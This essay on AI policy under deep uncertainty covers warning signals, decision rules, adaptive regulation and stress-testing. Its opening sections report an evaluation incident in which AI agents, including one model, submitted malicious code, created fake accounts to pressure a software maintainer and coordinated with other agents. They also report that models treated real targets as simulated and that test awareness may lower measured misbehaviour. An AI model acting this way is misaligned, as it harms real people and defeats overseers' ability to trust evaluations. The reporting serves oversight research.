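One recent warning came from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access and disabled some of the models' safety filters to find out what an attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by several models. In ten of them, an agent took action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 attempts.

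AISI (2026) later explained that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Other agents found the messages and used the accounts and files the first agent had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm.

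AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but took about nine weeks to put in place safeguards against another. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, and AISI published its report a week after containing the incident. It also paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring of tests and changed how it designed them, and it could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

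That was fast for a public body, but it depended on luck. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code before the security team noticed the data transfers, users might already have installed it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded that detecting an incident afterwards is not enough without strong safeguards and live oversight.

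The test cannot show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because its conditions were unusual. The task was nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards stranger methods, and nobody had told them not to use the internet or deceive people. But AISI's specialists, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour, had not anticipated the "extent and severity" of what the agents did. Agencies with less expertise would probably be more surprised.

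### When models suspect a test

A warning from a test is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July test in a simulation. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded for invalid reasons that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5.

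Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the lower attack rate. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

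A model can look safer merely because it identifies more tests as likely tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in 1% of those it identifies as likely tests. If it identifies half the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 5.5% of them. If it identifies 96%, they will see misbehaviour in about 1.4%. The measured rate falls by three-quarters, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed.

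Tests can also raise false alarms. A model might attack in a test because it has correctly concluded that nobody will be hurt, but never attack in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 also concluded that real people were fake, so a model's belief that its target is fake is a poor safeguard.

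Research on this problem has lagged behind the models. Uuk and colleagues' assessment covers models only up to mid-2025. It rated situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" on the evidence, but they warned that this rating was very sensitive to how they scored the studies. A regulator who relied on that assessment in late 2026 would badly underestimate how often the newest models suspect they are being tested.

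### Whether governments notice and act

Testers also need access to the models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without first submitting it to AISI for the first time. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute its new models. The US government had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release. It reversed this request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even with excellent testers and a prepared response, Britain could have lost its warning because of a decision in Washington.

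Even access before release may come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now appear earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing models. If AI speeds up research inside one company, outsiders may see no sign of it until the company chooses to publish something. A government would need signals like METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, but it cannot count on getting one from every developer if it depends on voluntary access.

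Sarma and colleagues doubt that a clear signal would be enough to change policy, since AI passed many striking milestones without much policy response. This is only moderately worrying, because passing a professional exam doesn't hurt anyone and governments may have been right not to respond. Whether they respond to signs of danger matters more, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. AISI changed its practices within weeks of its incident, and Anthropic delayed its next training run, although only briefly. The US government blocked two models, but Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI, and the EU postponed its duties while capabilities were growing unusually fast.

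### The costs of short warning and false alarms

Having little warning weakens harm detection the most, and harm detection can fail completely if the first serious incident is also the worst. It is less vulnerable if it includes monitoring that spots dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt.

Integration is vulnerable in another way, because its main measures take years to build and a government that starts them only after a warning will probably be late. Once built, the measures work with almost no warning. For example, working backups protect a hospital even against an attack nobody predicted.

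Oversight can respond fastest, but only where the legal power and specialists already exist. Officials could order a company to withdraw a model within days, but setting up inspections for an international slowdown would take longer.

False alarms reverse part of this ranking, and they could be common even if the tests are fairly accurate. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false. This may be worthwhile if each alarm leads to two more weeks of testing, but if each leads to a year-long ban, the government will block 95 safe models for a year to stop 45 dangerous ones.

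False alarms do the most damage to the restrictive parts of oversight. Companies lose revenue, the public loses useful products, and politicians may ignore the next alarm. Harm detection loses credibility too, though an unnecessary investigation does much less damage than an unnecessary ban. Integration usually loses least, because backups also help when a system fails for ordinary reasons, and workers can often use new skills even if their old jobs survive. But a large retraining scheme for the wrong occupations would still waste a lot of money and time.

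It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an alarm was false. If a warning leads hospitals to repair their software and no attack succeeds, critics may conclude that the danger was exaggerated. A forecast can also change investment and regulation enough to prevent what it predicted. Agencies should record what they expect to happen without a response, so that others can later judge whether the response changed the outcome.

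### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a record of response times. For each serious AI danger, an independent body could note when the first sign appeared, when officials noticed it, when they decided, when a measure took effect, and when harm occurred or would probably have occurred. AISI's incident provides most of these dates for a single case. A few dozen cases would show whether governments are usually weeks or years late, and which stage causes the delay. Surprise exercises could time the same stages for dangers that have not yet happened.

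Forecasters could help by predicting harms and response times as well as test scores, and by publishing all their questions in advance so that nobody can pick out the embarrassing or flattering ones afterwards. If their predictions were still too slow over several years in which the trend both rose and fell, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that forecasters have a lasting habit of underestimating.

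To find out how much warning they would have of a take-off, governments would need data from inside AI companies on how much AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues consider this speed-up the leading indicator most relevant to a sudden acceleration. Staff surveys would not be enough. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Direct measurements, such as how long comparable experiments take with and without AI, would be more convincing.

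Companies could reduce doubts about testing by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests and in closely monitored real use. Similar rates would suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested makes little difference to its behaviour. If misbehaviour were much more common in real use, a good test result would be weak grounds for delaying safeguards. For the most dangerous behaviour, nobody could responsibly collect the data from real use, so a government would have to decide on those safeguards without the comparison.

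## Decision rules for when probabilities are disputed

A government that has to decide before the evidence is conclusive could maximise expected value, as insurers do. It would list the possible futures, score each policy in each future, multiply each score by the probability of that future, add up the results for each policy, and choose the policy with the highest total. This method needs probabilities, and people disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough that a government should act on the estimate.

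### The case against risk estimates

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI reliably enough to guide policy. They accept that forecasts of test scores or economic effects can help officials, because forecasters build up a record on such questions, but they object to using extinction probabilities to justify restrictions.

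Most risk estimates come from counting past events. A car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

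A precise model can sometimes make up for a lack of historical cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed. The nearest equivalent for AI assumes that a human-level system needs about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

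That leaves personal judgement as the source of probabilities. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

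Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, which normally show whom to trust, can't do so for very rare events. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event. One reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better score.

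Even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives could justify halting AI development, so the choice of policy would in effect depend on a guess about the probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the other parts of the calculation are as uncertain as the probabilities. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction, and the restriction might even raise the risk it aims to reduce. How bad extinction would be depends on moral views, such as whether to count all the people who would never be born. It is also unclear how to weigh the damage to a democracy when the state limits freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. They therefore favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the key assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

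### Why some weighting is hard to avoid

These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but a government still has to weigh futures against each other. If it leaves AI development unrestricted, it acts as if the danger were small enough to accept, and people who reasonably think otherwise have to live with the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, a judgement that also lacks a reference class.

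Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote the philosopher John Broome's advice to keep using expected value in climate policy and "do your best with probabilities and values". They explain that many analysts resist this advice because a policy that is best on someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude.

Disputes over probabilities may arise partly because experts are asked for a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a die to separate chance from ignorance. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, you might give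 a probability of 1/3. All three answers are reasonable, and the gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance.

Ignorance about AI catastrophe outweighs the evidence for or against it. An expert who gives a probability of 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe. Or the expert might have almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.1% in catastrophe, 0.3% in no catastrophe, and ignorance about the other 99.6%. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is belief plus ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn therefore wants officials who discuss a risk to also ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it.

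Reporting both belief and plausibility would be an easy improvement, and it would show where more research could help. It won't settle which policy to choose when belief is close to zero and plausibility is close to one. Lohn also warns that the two figures do not always work as lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when experts contradict each other.

### Four policies in three futures

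To see how much depends on the decision rule, suppose officials score four policies from 0 to 100 under each of the three trajectories for AI capability. Each of the first three policies prioritises one programme, and the fourth mixes the programmes. The scores are invented.

| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection first | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Oversight first | 40 | 55 | 70 |
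| Integration first | 80 | 58 | 10 |
| Mixed | 60 | 55 | 35 |

Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the score of policy *a* in future *s*.

Under the expected value rule, officials give each future *s* a weight *p*(*s*), with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the policy *a* with the highest sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) over all futures. If the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, integration has the highest expected value, at 0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 58 + 0.1 × 10 = 64.2.

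The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, which uses no weights. Officials find each policy's lowest score, min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*), and choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. Oversight wins because it never scores below 40.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret. The regret of policy *a* in future *s* is the best score available in that future minus the policy's own score, or max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*), where *b* ranges over all the policies. Officials choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The mix has regrets of 20, 5 and 35. Every other policy has a regret of at least 40 in at least one future, so they would choose the mix.

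Satisficing means seeking a good-enough result. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea, had in mind a person who examines options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one. Officials who can see all their options at once could instead set a threshold *c* and choose the policy *a* that meets it (*u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *c*) in the most futures *s*. With a threshold of 60, detection meets it in two futures and each of the other policies in only one.

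| Policy | Expected value | Lowest score | Largest regret | Futures with at least 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection first | 61 | 20 | 50 | **2** |
| Oversight first | 49 | **40** | 40 | 1 |
| Integration first | **64.2** | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| Mixed | 55.5 | 35 | **35** | 1 |

The same scores therefore lead to four different policies under four sensible rules, so officials who agreed on every fact in the first table could still disagree about which policy to choose.

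### How easily the answers change

Suppose officials are unsure how likely take-off is but think the odds of a slowdown against continued progress are 5 to 4. If *p* is the probability they give take-off, the expected value of integration is about 70.2 − 60.2*p* and that of oversight is about 46.7 + 23.3*p*. Integration has the highest expected value of the four policies when *p* is below about 28%, and oversight has the highest when *p* is above that.

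People can agree on a policy without settling their dispute over the probability of take-off if their estimates fall on the same side of 28%. Those who put it at 1% and at 20% would both choose integration, while those at 20% and 40% would choose differently. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 would favour oversight, if such automation counts as take-off. Someone who refuses to give any probability but chooses integration over oversight is still acting as if take-off were less likely than 28%.

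Giving every possibility the same weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If each of the three trajectories gets a third of the weight, oversight has the highest weighted average, at 55. If each of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios gets a fifth, take-off gets only 20% of the weight and integration has the highest average, at 57.2.

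The mix never has the highest expected value in this example. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of detection first and a one-third chance of oversight first would average 60, 58.3 and 36.7 in the three futures, which is at least as good as the mix in each. So for any set of weights, either detection or oversight has a higher expected value than the mix. Anyone who favours the mix needs a different rule, or a reason to think that the scores undervalue it. If the programmes reinforced each other enough to add five points to the mix in every future, it would have the highest expected value whenever the weight on take-off was between about 20% and 35%.

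A weakness of minimax regret is that removing one policy can change the choice among the others, even when nothing about them has changed. Suppose the finance ministry rejects the integration-first policy as too expensive. The best available score in a slowdown then falls from 80 to 70, which reduces oversight's largest regret from 40 to 30. The mix still has a largest regret of 35, so officials who use this rule would switch from the mix to oversight.

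Under satisficing, the winning policy depends on where the bar is set. Detection alone wins when the bar is above 58 and no higher than 60, and it ties with integration at 58. All four policies tie at 55, and oversight wins at 40 because it meets the bar in every future.

The rules that don't use probabilities also rely heavily on the scores. If a critic thinks oversight would mostly fail in a take-off and cuts its score there from 70 to 30, the choice becomes the mix under maximin and detection under minimax regret. Expected value and regret need more precise scores than maximin does, because they depend on the size of the gaps between scores, not just their order.

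### Info-gap and the first estimate

Info-gap theory is meant to combine a best guess with caution about it. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends "robust satisficing", which means choosing the option that gives a good enough result under the widest range of circumstances. Ben-Haim, who developed info-gap theory, measures that range by how wrong an estimate could be with the result still good enough.

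Officials start with their best estimate, *p̃*, and a minimum standard, *c*. For each policy they find the largest error *α* for which the policy still meets the standard at every value of *p* between *p̃* − *α* and *p̃* + *α*. They then choose the policy that tolerates the largest error:

*α̂*(*a*) = the largest *α* such that *EV*(*a*, *p*) ≥ *c* whenever |*p* − *p̃*| ≤ *α*

Here *EV*(*a*, *p*) is the expected value of policy *a* when take-off has weight *p*, with the other two weights kept in the ratio 5 to 4. Suppose the best estimate for take-off is 10% and the standard is an expected value of at least 55. Integration meets the standard until the weight on take-off reaches about 25%, so it tolerates an error of 15 percentage points. Detection tolerates an error of 13 points, and the mix only two. Oversight does not meet the standard even if the estimate is correct.

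If officials lower the standard to 48, the mix becomes the most robust policy. It tolerates an error of about 33 points, compared with about 29 for detection and about 27 for integration. This is a reasonable argument for a mixed programme, which gives up some benefit in the expected future to get a modest result across a wider range of futures.

Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, objects that the search begins at the first estimate and spreads outwards. Under severe uncertainty that estimate may be badly wrong, and a policy's performance near a wrong estimate is weak evidence of its performance elsewhere. The example supports his objection, because the choice of policy still depends on the disputed estimate. With the standard at 55, officials who start from an estimate of 10% choose integration, while those who start from 40% choose oversight, the only policy that meets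 the standard there.

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is a form of maximin, because it judges each policy by its worst result within the chosen range. Ben-Haim replies that the theory doesn't look for the worst case overall, which may be unlimited. Info-gap's defenders add that nobody has anything better than a best estimate, and that officials benefit from knowing how wrong it can be before a policy fails. They are right, and this makes info-gap a useful check on a decision when people roughly agree on the estimate. When their estimates differ by a factor of 100, it is safer to search the whole range of futures, as computer-based stress tests do.

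### What could justify a rule

For now, the choice between these rules has to rest on whether their reasoning is sound, because there isn't enough evidence about their results to settle it. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods for deep uncertainty are recent, while the decisions they guide will play out over decades or longer. Studies have examined how officials use and perceive the methods, but not whether the long-run outcomes were better.

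Maximin is the easiest rule to criticise. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the views the evidence allows to a committee, and object that rules of this type let the most extreme member decide. In the payoff table, even if the mix scored 100 in the first two futures, maximin would still choose oversight, because the mix scores 35 in a take-off and oversight never scores below 40. The rule doesn't reliably favour oversight either. If someone added a fourth future in which a government abuses its powers over AI, and scored oversight at 5 there and the other policies at 50, maximin would choose the mix, however unlikely that future was. Someone might accept this when the worst outcome is irreversible and the other gains are small, but then the argument depends on those facts as well as on the rule.

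Robust satisficing is less extreme, since a single scenario can't outweigh all the others. However, counting the futures in which a policy passes may bring probabilities back unnoticed, because it amounts to treating every future as equally likely and maximising the chance of meeting the bar. The result then depends on how officials divide up the possibilities. If they split take-off into three versions, according to which company or country leads, and score the policies the same in each, detection loses its lead simply because take-off is described in more detail, with oversight reaching 60 in three of the five futures and detection in two.

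As a partial solution, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that officials could count sets of probabilities instead of futures, and choose the policy whose expected value is good enough under the largest share of the sets that the evidence allows. If the evidence is too thin for any one set to be correct, this count is not itself a probability. They are unsure how many people this will convince. Analysts who use these methods often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists. The solution also does not help anyone who counts futures directly, because exactly one future will happen.

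Mogensen and Thorstad are more confident about how to define a good enough policy. Analysts in this field usually define it as one with low regret, partly because decision-makers do not want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, for a reason borrowed from the study of elections. Suppose 60% of voters want a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% want only a tax. If two versions of the combined policy are on the ballot and each gets 30%, the tax-only policy wins although most voters oppose it. Under approval voting, people can vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the combined policy would probably vote for both versions and one would win.

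With a fixed bar, as in approval voting, whether a policy passes depends only on its own results, so adding or removing another policy cannot change how the remaining ones compare. Such changes can alter the comparison when the bar is based on regret, as the removal of integration showed. This matters in government, where a department can easily present one proposal as three or withdraw a rival proposal before the meeting.

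The risk of catastrophe is another reason to judge policies against a fixed minimum. If runaway warming were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could prevent it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. A government that wants to avoid disaster should therefore consider how bad a policy's outcome is, as well as how it compares with the alternatives. It could first reject any policy that falls below the minimum in too many futures, then choose among the rest on other grounds. Where to set the minimum and how many failures to allow are political judgements.

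### A hard limit on development

These ideas can also guide the design of a single regulation. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) applies a form of maximin to a government's uncertainty about what the firm it regulates will learn about its own technology.

In one model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. A firm chooses how far to develop it, and nobody can reverse the development. For AI, the level of development could be the number of operations used to train a system. More development is better for society if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful. The firm and its regulator start with the same probability that it is harmful. Both learn as development continues, but the firm learns more. The firm is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm or because it is racing its competitors.

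The regulator can tax or subsidise development at each level, and can change the rates as it learns. It looks for the policy that does best when the firm's learning and its appetite for risk are the worst possible for society:

max over policies of [min over the firm's learning and preferences of *E*(*v*)]

In this formula, *E*(*v*) is the expected benefit to society. The regulator uses expected value to judge whether the technology is harmful, and maximin for everything it doesn't know about the firm.

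Under the best policy, the regulator neither taxes nor subsidises extra development up to a certain level, and forbids any beyond it. It sets the limit where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It raises the limit when the evidence is reassuring and lowers it when the evidence is worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive sandbox, after the schemes in which financial regulators let firms test new products under relaxed rules.

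An example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose that at some level of development, the firm would continue if it thought the technology was at least 70% likely to be safe, but the regulator would require 90%. If the firm privately concludes that the probability is 60%, it stops, and the regulator would have agreed. This is why the regulator should leave the firm alone below the limit. A tax might make the firm stop too early, and a subsidy might keep it going after bad news.

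If the firm thinks the figure is 80%, it continues even though the regulator would want it to stop. If it thinks the figure is 95%, both would want development to continue. The regulator can't tell these cases apart, because it doesn't know what the firm has learned and the firm has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. A hard limit stops development in both cases, so society loses some benefits when the firm is rightly very confident but is protected when the firm is only fairly confident.

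Koh and Sanguanmoo use "weak optimism" to describe the dangerous case in which the firm is confident enough to continue but not confident enough to satisfy the regulator. They show that weak optimism can grow simply because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose the firm starts out 75% confident that its technology is safe, and each stage of development has a one-in-five chance of revealing the danger if the technology is harmful. After three stages without bad news, the firm is about 85% confident, which is enough for the firm but not for the regulator. A little learning can therefore be worse than none, because in the worst case the firm's confidence grows just fast enough to keep it going at every stage.

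An ordinary tax gives poor protection against this. In one of their examples, the firm and society differ only in how much they dislike risk, with higher numbers meaning more caution. With society at 2 and the firm at 1.6, society's worst-case payoff under a proportional tax levels off at about −3 as the technology becomes more powerful. With the firm at 1.4, that payoff falls without limit. A small difference in caution can therefore matter a great deal when a technology can transform living standards.

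In the model, the regulator is never tempted to abandon the sandbox halfway, which makes it more credible. Even when the worst case doesn't happen, the sandbox does at least as well as any other policy that has the same worst-case guarantee and doesn't switch back and forth between penalising and rewarding development. In the September 2024 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo also had the firm pay a fixed fee to take part, because they counted government revenue as a benefit. The main model in the November 2025 version leaves out revenue and has no fee.

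### What the limit takes for granted

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't recommend this kind of caution for every decision, and they acknowledge that a real regulator could set the limit too low or too high. They also leave out political feasibility and international coordination. A limit that binds American firms but not Chinese ones would not stop the technology from advancing. The regulator would also need to be able to measure development and to keep lowering a cap on training operations as algorithms improved.

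The result depends on the firm being less cautious than society. That seems reasonable for a company in a race, but a company that feared lawsuits or public anger might stop sooner than society would like, and a limit would not correct that. The policies compared in the model also take effect before anyone knows whether the technology is harmful. Making firms pay for the harm afterwards could in theory align their interests with society's, but a firm can't pay for damage far larger than its assets.

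Real sandboxes provide little support so far. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews ten years of financial schemes that relaxed rules for firms and gave them guidance. The available evidence suggests that participating firms benefited, but it doesn't show what happened to regulation more broadly. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that some schemes may have disappointed partly because regulators became sponsors of the firms they had selected. This sponsorship works like a subsidy and makes a firm slower to stop when it learns something bad.

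The most important assumption is that the regulator starts with a probability that the technology is harmful. Suppose each unit of development brings 10 units of benefit if the technology is safe, and *l* units of development cause *l*² units of harm if it is not. Suppose also that the regulator learns nothing as development proceeds. If the probability of harm is *q*, the best limit on development is 5(1 − *q*)/*q*. A regulator who puts that probability at 1% would set the limit at 495 units, and one who puts it at 25% would set it at 15. The method protects a government that doesn't know what a company has learned, but the government still has to choose which of those probabilities to start from.

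## Stress-testing policies and planning to adapt

Robust decision making, RAND's approach to deep uncertainty, lets officials postpone arguing about probabilities until they know whether the probabilities would change their choice of policy. They start with a policy and look for conditions under which it would fail. Then they ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another policy to be better. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method.

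### Finding out where a policy fails

Suppose a government opens a unit of 60 specialists who test new AI models before release and investigate reports of serious incidents. Each specialist costs $350,000 a year, which is IFP's estimate for CAISI. The other numbers in this example are hypothetical.

Analysts begin by listing what is uncertain, which policies the government could choose, how it will measure success, and how all of these are related. The uncertainties in this case are the number of new models each year, from 20 to 60, and the number of serious incidents, from 100 to 900. The unit succeeds if it finishes its work. A test takes 30 weeks of one specialist's time, an investigation takes three, and each specialist works 45 weeks a year. The unit therefore has 2,700 weeks of working time, and it is overloaded when:

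30 × models + 3 × incidents > 2,700

The analysts then run the policy through many possible futures. If they spread 1,000 of them evenly over both ranges, the unit is overloaded in about 500. That count depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so it doesn't mean the unit has a 50% chance of failing. If they allowed for up to 1,700 incidents a year, the same unit would be overloaded in about 750 of the 1,000 futures.

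Knowing what the failures have in common is more useful. In scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a simple description that picks out the failing futures, such as "more than 600 incidents a year". *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) explains two measures of how good a description is. Coverage is the share of all failing futures that fit the description, and density is the share of futures fitting the description that are failures.

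| Description | Futures that fit it | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 incidents | 500 | 438 | 88% | 88% |
| More than 600 incidents | 375 | 359 | 72% | 96% |
| More than 700 incidents | 250 | 250 | 50% | 100% |

The first description covers most of the failures, but it also fits some futures in which the unit copes. The last fits only failures but misses half of them. Analysts can often improve both figures by adding conditions, though officials then find the description harder to remember and use. With two uncertainties, a person could find these patterns on a graph, but real studies may have dozens, so analysts need the algorithm.

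Once they know where the policy fails, the analysts can revise it and compare the alternatives.

| Policy | Annual cost | Futures in which the unit is overloaded | Models left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 specialists, every model tested | $21 million | About 500 | None |
| 60 specialists, half the models tested | $21 million | About 250 | Half |
| 90 specialists, every model tested | $31.5 million | About 35 | None |

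Officials need to discuss probabilities only at this stage. The extra 30 specialists cost $10.5 million a year. If an overloaded year would do $42 million of damage, the specialists are worth hiring when the chance of overload is above roughly 25%. Officials can agree to hire them if all their estimates are above that figure. If none of the policies is good enough, the analysts design another and repeat the process.

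### Deciding in advance when to change policy

A government could also start with 60 specialists and hire more if it needs them, but then it has to decide when. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to plan such changes. It defines a tipping point as the condition under which a policy stops meeting its objective. Officials watch signposts, such as the number of incidents, and take a planned step when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger.

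Suppose developers release 30 new models a year, and the unit receives 200 incident reports in its first year. It can handle up to 600 reports a year. At 600, it would spend two-thirds of its time on investigations, although the government may have set it up mainly to test models. How soon it reaches 600 depends on how fast incidents grow.

| Arrangement | Incidents a year it can handle | Limit reached if incidents double every year | Limit reached if they double every four years |
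|---|---|---|---|
| 60 specialists, every model tested | 600 | After 1.6 years | After 6.3 years |
| 60 specialists, half the models tested | 750 | After 1.9 years | After 7.6 years |
| 90 specialists, every model tested | 1,050 | After 2.4 years | After 9.6 years |

Haasnoot and colleagues, who work mainly on water, do not need exact dates. For a flood defence, it may be enough to know that the tipping point is about 50 years away, within a range of 40 to 60. The range for the AI unit is proportionally much wider, since the latest date is four times as far away as the earliest.

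The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because new staff take time to recruit. If recruitment takes a year and incidents double every year, the government has to start hiring at 300 incidents. But if incidents double only every four years, the same trigger would bring in the new specialists three years too early, at a cost of $31.5 million. A better trigger would account for growth. For example, the government could start hiring when the current growth rate would bring incidents to 600 within a year.

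Haasnoot and colleagues draw the possible sequences of policies like a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends where the policy stops working, and policymakers can switch to another line before then. The unit could test fewer models, hire more specialists, or split into a testing agency and an incident agency. Suppose the split needs a law that takes two years to pass. If incidents double every year, even a unit of 90 will be overloaded 2.4 years after opening, so the legislature would have to start work on the law within five months of the opening. Someone who considered the steps one at a time might leave the law until last and start it too late.

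The planners also look for measures that make the first policy last longer. A standard report form that cut each investigation from three weeks of work to two would let the original unit handle 900 incidents a year. That is a bigger gain than testing only half the models would bring, and all the models would still be tested.

Kwakkel and colleagues applied robust decision making and adaptive pathways to a simplified stretch of the Rhine delta and found that the two methods complement each other. Robust decision making identifies the conditions that cause problems, and adaptive pathways let planners respond over time. To combine the methods, the researchers adopt a rule from earlier work. Planners deal immediately with an uncertainty that contributes to every type of failure, and they monitor and adapt to an uncertainty that contributes to only one. A government might therefore hire specialists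 now if a shortage of them contributes to every type of failure, but only prepare a response to stolen models if theft contributes to one.

### The Colorado River and the Thames

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal water agency, began studying whether the river could keep supplying them until 2060. They combined many sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to produce 23,508 possible futures. A computer model simulated the river and its reservoirs month by month in each future.

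Scenario discovery identified two conditions that together posed the main danger to the lower states. Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, was at risk of falling too low if the river's average flow dropped below 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres) and there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could take them seriously without believing any particular climate forecast.

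The study then compared four packages of measures, such as desalination, reuse of wastewater and conservation on farms. In the simulations, managers watched two reservoirs and the last five years of flow, and added the next measure whenever these fell below set levels. One package contained only the measures that two competing packages shared. It kept down costs and controversy, but also limited how much the states could reduce the danger. A list of AI measures that every camp accepts may have the same weakness.

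The states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret. A later analysis by Bloom found that if a severe decline in the river's flow was about 30% likely, probably none of the packages would be enough, and the states would need more radical changes such as water markets. Bloom also simulated how a planner's beliefs would change as new flow data arrived. In one simulation, severe decline was happening, but a planner who initially gave it a 25% chance was still not certain of it by 2040. Signposts can therefore be slow to settle a dispute even when people measure them well.

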